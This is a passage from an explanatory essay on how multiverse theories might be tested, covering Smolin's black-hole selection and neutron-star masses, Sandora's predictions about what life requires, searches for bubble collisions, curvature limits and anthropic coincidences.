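Smolin argues that some ensemble theories can be tested. Suppose a theory describes how universes form and implies that almost all of them have some property. If no known law requires that property and we can check whether our universe has it, the theory can fail. The test does not require counting observers, unless life is so much more common in the exceptions that it makes up for their rarity. A failed test would count against the proposed process, but other universes might still exist for some other reason.

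### Universes that reproduce

Smolin's example is cosmological natural selection, his theory that universes reproduce through black holes and that each new universe's constants differ slightly from its parent's. Suppose that universes of one kind each produce 100 black holes and universes of another kind produce 110. If the constants stayed the same, the second kind would have about 117 times as many descendants as the first after 50 generations. When the constants also change a little each time, most universes should end up near a peak in black hole production, where almost any small change in a constant would reduce the number of black holes.

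Physicists can check whether our universe is near such a peak by calculating what different constants would do to stars, without having to define an observer. The theory also explains, without referring to life, why our universe is friendly to it. Most known black holes come from massive stars, which form in cold clouds of gas that carbon and oxygen compounds help to cool. Carbon and oxygen, which life needs, would therefore also help universes to reproduce.

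The theory still has a counting problem. The figure of 117 comes from comparing universes generation by generation. If we could count all the universes that existed at a given time, those that made black holes soonest would have an advantage, even if they made fewer in the end.

The best-known test of the theory concerns neutron stars, the dense remnants that some massive stars leave when they explode. A remnant above a certain mass collapses into a black hole, so a lower limit means more black holes. In a model by the physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown, the limit depends on the mass of the strange quark. If this quark is light enough, particles called kaons collect in the neutron star's core and make it easier to compress, which lowers the limit. The quark's mass seems to have little effect on how many massive stars form, so if the theory is right, the quark should be light enough to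 lower the limit.

Smolin accordingly predicted that no neutron star would be heavier than about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun. He later raised the limit to 2, after nuclear physicists revised their models. In 2010 astronomers reported a neutron star of about 1.97 solar masses, and they later measured two others at 2.08 ± 0.07 and 2.35 ± 0.17. These results refute the original limit. They count less decisively against the revised one, since the heaviest star exceeds it by only about twice the uncertainty.

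The predicted limit came from combining the theory of selection with a model of very dense matter, and either could be wrong. If kaons would not collect in the core even with a somewhat lighter strange quark, or if a core containing them could support more than two solar masses, then no small change in the quark's mass would produce many more black holes, and our universe could still be near a peak. Even so, astronomers could find evidence against this ensemble theory by measuring the masses of stars in our own galaxy.

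Alexander Vilenkin raised a different objection in 2006. If Λ stays positive forever, quantum fluctuations in empty space will occasionally produce black holes, just as they would produce Boltzmann brains, and these black holes would eventually outnumber those made by stars. Raising Λ would make them form faster and so increase the number of black holes, so Vilenkin concluded that our universe is not near a peak.

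Smolin replied that this argument relies on unlikely assumptions about how quantum gravity behaves over the largest and smallest distances. It assumes that our present theories hold over times immensely longer than the age of the universe, and that black holes born from fluctuations produce new universes as those formed by collapsing stars do. It would also fail if dark energy faded away. Still, the objection shows that the theory must specify which black holes count as offspring, and that this choice can determine whether the theory has already failed.

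### What life needs as a prediction

Sandora derives tests even from an ordinary random ensemble. Some assumptions about life would make our constants very improbable in such an ensemble, so if the ensemble exists, those assumptions should turn out to be false.

In almost all the cosmological scenarios that Sandora considers, the ensemble fits badly with the claims that life needs a planet of roughly Earth's mass, a temperate orbit, or a large moon to keep the planet's axis steady. It also fits badly with some theories of how life began, especially the theory that energetic particles from the Sun supplied the chemical ingredients, and to a lesser extent the theories that extreme ultraviolet light supplied them or that life arrived from elsewhere in space. Many astronomers looking for life assume it needs a rocky planet in a temperate orbit, so a survey that confirmed this would be a serious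 setback for the ensemble.

Sandora calculates the probability that an observer would find galaxies as dense as ours under several assumptions about supernovae, which are more dangerous in denser galaxies. The probability is 0.024 if supernovae make 1 percent of planetary systems in our universe uninhabitable, and 0.004 if they make 10 percent uninhabitable. The ensemble therefore predicts that supernovae rarely end life on planets.

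Other predictions concern grand unified theories, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces have equal strengths at some very high energy. A "rigid" theory fixes the relation between their strengths at low energies, which is compatible with the ensemble. In a "flexible" theory, the masses of certain heavy particles vary between universes, so this relation also varies, and the weights depend very steeply on the strength of electromagnetism. With the numbers Sandora gives for one common theory, raising that strength from its actual value of 1/137 to 1/100 multiplies the weight by about 10^16. Our weak electromagnetism would then be extremely unusual. For one combination of assumptions about life, the lowest probability falls from 0.2 to 8 × 10^-13.

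The results for dark matter are less extreme. Sandora combined 4,500 sets of assumptions about life with each of 12 cosmological scenarios. In the most favourable scenario, 32 of the 4,500 sets gave all the observed quantities a probability above 0.1. None did in the two scenarios in which dark matter consists of particles left over when the early universe became too thin for them to destroy one another, and the excess of matter over antimatter arose by a high-energy process called the Affleck–Dine mechanism. The best set in the better of these two scenarios reached 0.08, so discovering that both hypotheses are true would be only mild evidence against the ensemble.

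All these results depend on assumed priors. Sandora gives equal weight to equal intervals of the strengths of the forces. For the couplings that determine the masses of quarks and electrons, Sandora gives equal weight to equal factors, partly because the measured couplings look as though they came from such a distribution. Sandora treats the amplitude of the early universe's unevenness the same way, partly because our value is then typical. Because the observed values helped to choose these priors, neither the couplings nor the amplitude can provide a completely independent test. Sandora also uses the scale-factor cutoff and assumes that the laws have the same form in every universe.

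An earlier paper in the series found that the choice among reasonable priors affected the results much less than the assumptions about life did. If so, the greatest obstacle is not knowing what life requires. We can't tell whether life needs a large moon until astronomers have found a fair number of inhabited planets, and so far we know of one. Even then, the findings would test the general idea of varying constants together with these priors, and would provide little evidence about whether eternal inflation produced the variation.

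### Collisions between bubbles

We might also observe another universe's effect on our own, but only if the two belong to one connected spacetime, as in eternal inflation.

In the version of eternal inflation in which bubbles form by tunnelling, a second bubble that formed close enough to ours would collide with it. The impact would slightly change the course of inflation in part of our bubble, leaving a round patch in the microwave background a little warmer or cooler than its surroundings. Smeenk accepts that finding such a mark, with the right characteristics, would be direct evidence of another universe that doesn't depend on reasoning about observers.

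Stephen Feeney, Hiranya Peiris and colleagues published the first systematic search for collisions in 2011, using seven years of data from the WMAP satellite. Because ordinary random variations also produce round patches, they picked out candidates and then compared how well the data fitted a universe with collisions and one without. The data did not justify adding collisions to the standard theory. An improved search of the same data, published in 2013, found with 95 percent confidence that the expected number of detectable collisions over the whole sky was below 4.

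This limit applies only to collisions strong enough to detect. Bubbles may form so rarely that none has ever hit ours, or inflation inside our bubble may have lasted long enough to stretch the marks far beyond the region we can see. Finding a collision would therefore be much stronger evidence for eternal inflation than finding none is against it. If a theory gave a 1 percent chance of a visible collision, failing to find one would lower its odds relative to a rival without collisions by only 1 percent. Smolin criticizes such "one way predictions", which would support a theory if they succeeded but would not change its supporters' minds if they failed.

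### What curvature would show

Measurements of the curvature of space could count more clearly against eternal inflation. The angles of a very large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees in a space with positive curvature, and to less in one with negative curvature. A bubble that forms by tunnelling has negative curvature inside. Inflation then flattens it, reducing the relative contribution of curvature by a factor of e², or about 7, each time space expands by a factor of e. Five such expansions beyond the number needed would reduce it by a factor of about 22,000. We could therefore expect to measure this curvature only if inflation inside our bubble ended almost as soon as it could have.

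Cosmologists express the curvature of space as a fraction of the density that would make space flat. In 2012 Matthew Kleban and Marjorie Schillo concluded that positive curvature larger than about 1 part in 10,000 would rule out both kinds of eternal inflation in our past, the kind with tunnelling and the kind in which a field slides and fluctuates. Negative curvature of that size would rule out the sliding kind but would be compatible with tunnelling. A sliding field keeps inflation going forever only where its fluctuations are very large. Since our surroundings are very smooth, inflation must have continued long after our region left that stage, which would have made space almost exactly flat.

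The Planck satellite's final results, published in 2018, gave a curvature of 0.0007 ± 0.0019 when combined with galaxy surveys. This is consistent with flat space, but the uncertainty is about 19 times the curvature of 0.0001 that would decide the question. Better measurements can't lower that threshold much, because ordinary variations in density across the region we can see also produce a small apparent curvature.

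A single universe that inflated only briefly could also have negative curvature, so finding it would not prove that we live in a bubble. If space is flat to within 1 part in 10,000, that will fit both eternal inflation and a single universe that inflated for a long time.

### Constants near the edge

Aguirre suggests that even without the full calculation, anthropic explanations lead to two general predictions. One is that constants explained this way should lie near the edge of the range that permits observers. If the weights rise as a constant increases and observers disappear above some maximum, most observers will find a value not far below that maximum. If the weights are equal for equal intervals and observers are equally common everywhere below the maximum, 90 percent of them will find a value within a factor of ten of it. If the weights fall as the constant increases, we should expect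 a value near the minimum instead. Without an ensemble, it would be more natural to expect a value somewhere inside the range.

The prediction is loose, because the distance from the edge depends on how steeply the weights rise and how suddenly observers disappear. It also fails if every factor of ten has about the same weight, since observers could then be anywhere in the range. It is informative only when the range is wide. According to calculations that Tegmark and colleagues cite, a change of about 1 percent in the quantity that sets the masses of the elementary particles would greatly reduce the amount of either carbon or oxygen that stars make. If life needs both, every observer must be close to both edges, and we learn nothing about the weights from finding ourselves there.

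The results so far are mixed. By one estimate, galaxies could not form if the total density of matter were less than about 3.5 times that of ordinary matter. In our universe the ratio is about 6, fairly close to that minimum, and in all of Sandora's cosmological scenarios between 42 and 59 percent of observers should find a ratio of 6 or less. The unevenness of the early universe does not fit this pattern of lying near a limit. Its amplitude is about 1 part in 100,000, roughly midway on a logarithmic scale between the estimated limits of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The cosmological constant also seems to be well inside its range, if recent estimates of star formation are right.

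### Coincidences between unrelated quantities

The other general prediction is that we should keep finding coincidences between physically unrelated quantities. The densities of dark energy, dark matter and ordinary matter are all within a factor of about a hundred of one another, and no known law connects them. Aguirre points out that an anthropic explanation could connect them, because the number of galaxies in a universe depends on all three densities and only certain combinations produce many observers.

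If that is the explanation, it should also apply to future discoveries, and dark matter offers a test. Aguirre and Tegmark argued that if observers need a particular total density of dark matter, unrelated kinds may well have comparable densities, whereas otherwise one kind would probably dominate. In the example of two kinds whose weights are proportional to their densities, there is a 94 percent chance that each makes up at least a tenth of the total.

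Tegmark and colleagues conclude from this that if experimenters discover WIMPs, hypothetical heavy particles that hardly interact with ordinary matter, they should measure the density of WIMPs precisely and compare it with the density of dark matter that astronomers observe. If an experiment estimated the two densities to be roughly equal, many physicists would consider the problem solved, but on this reasoning axions could still make up a comparable share of dark matter. In favourable cases, a suitable particle collider might determine the WIMP density to within a few percent.

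Aguirre thinks that even determined sceptics might accept the anthropic approach if dark matter turned out to have several components in comparable amounts and dark energy to consist of three independent substances. If cosmologists have already found all the main ingredients of the universe, and its constants lie in the middle of a wide habitable range, the anthropic approach would lose almost all its appeal. A single kind of dark matter would be weaker evidence against the approach, because weights that favour low densities would also let one kind dominate.
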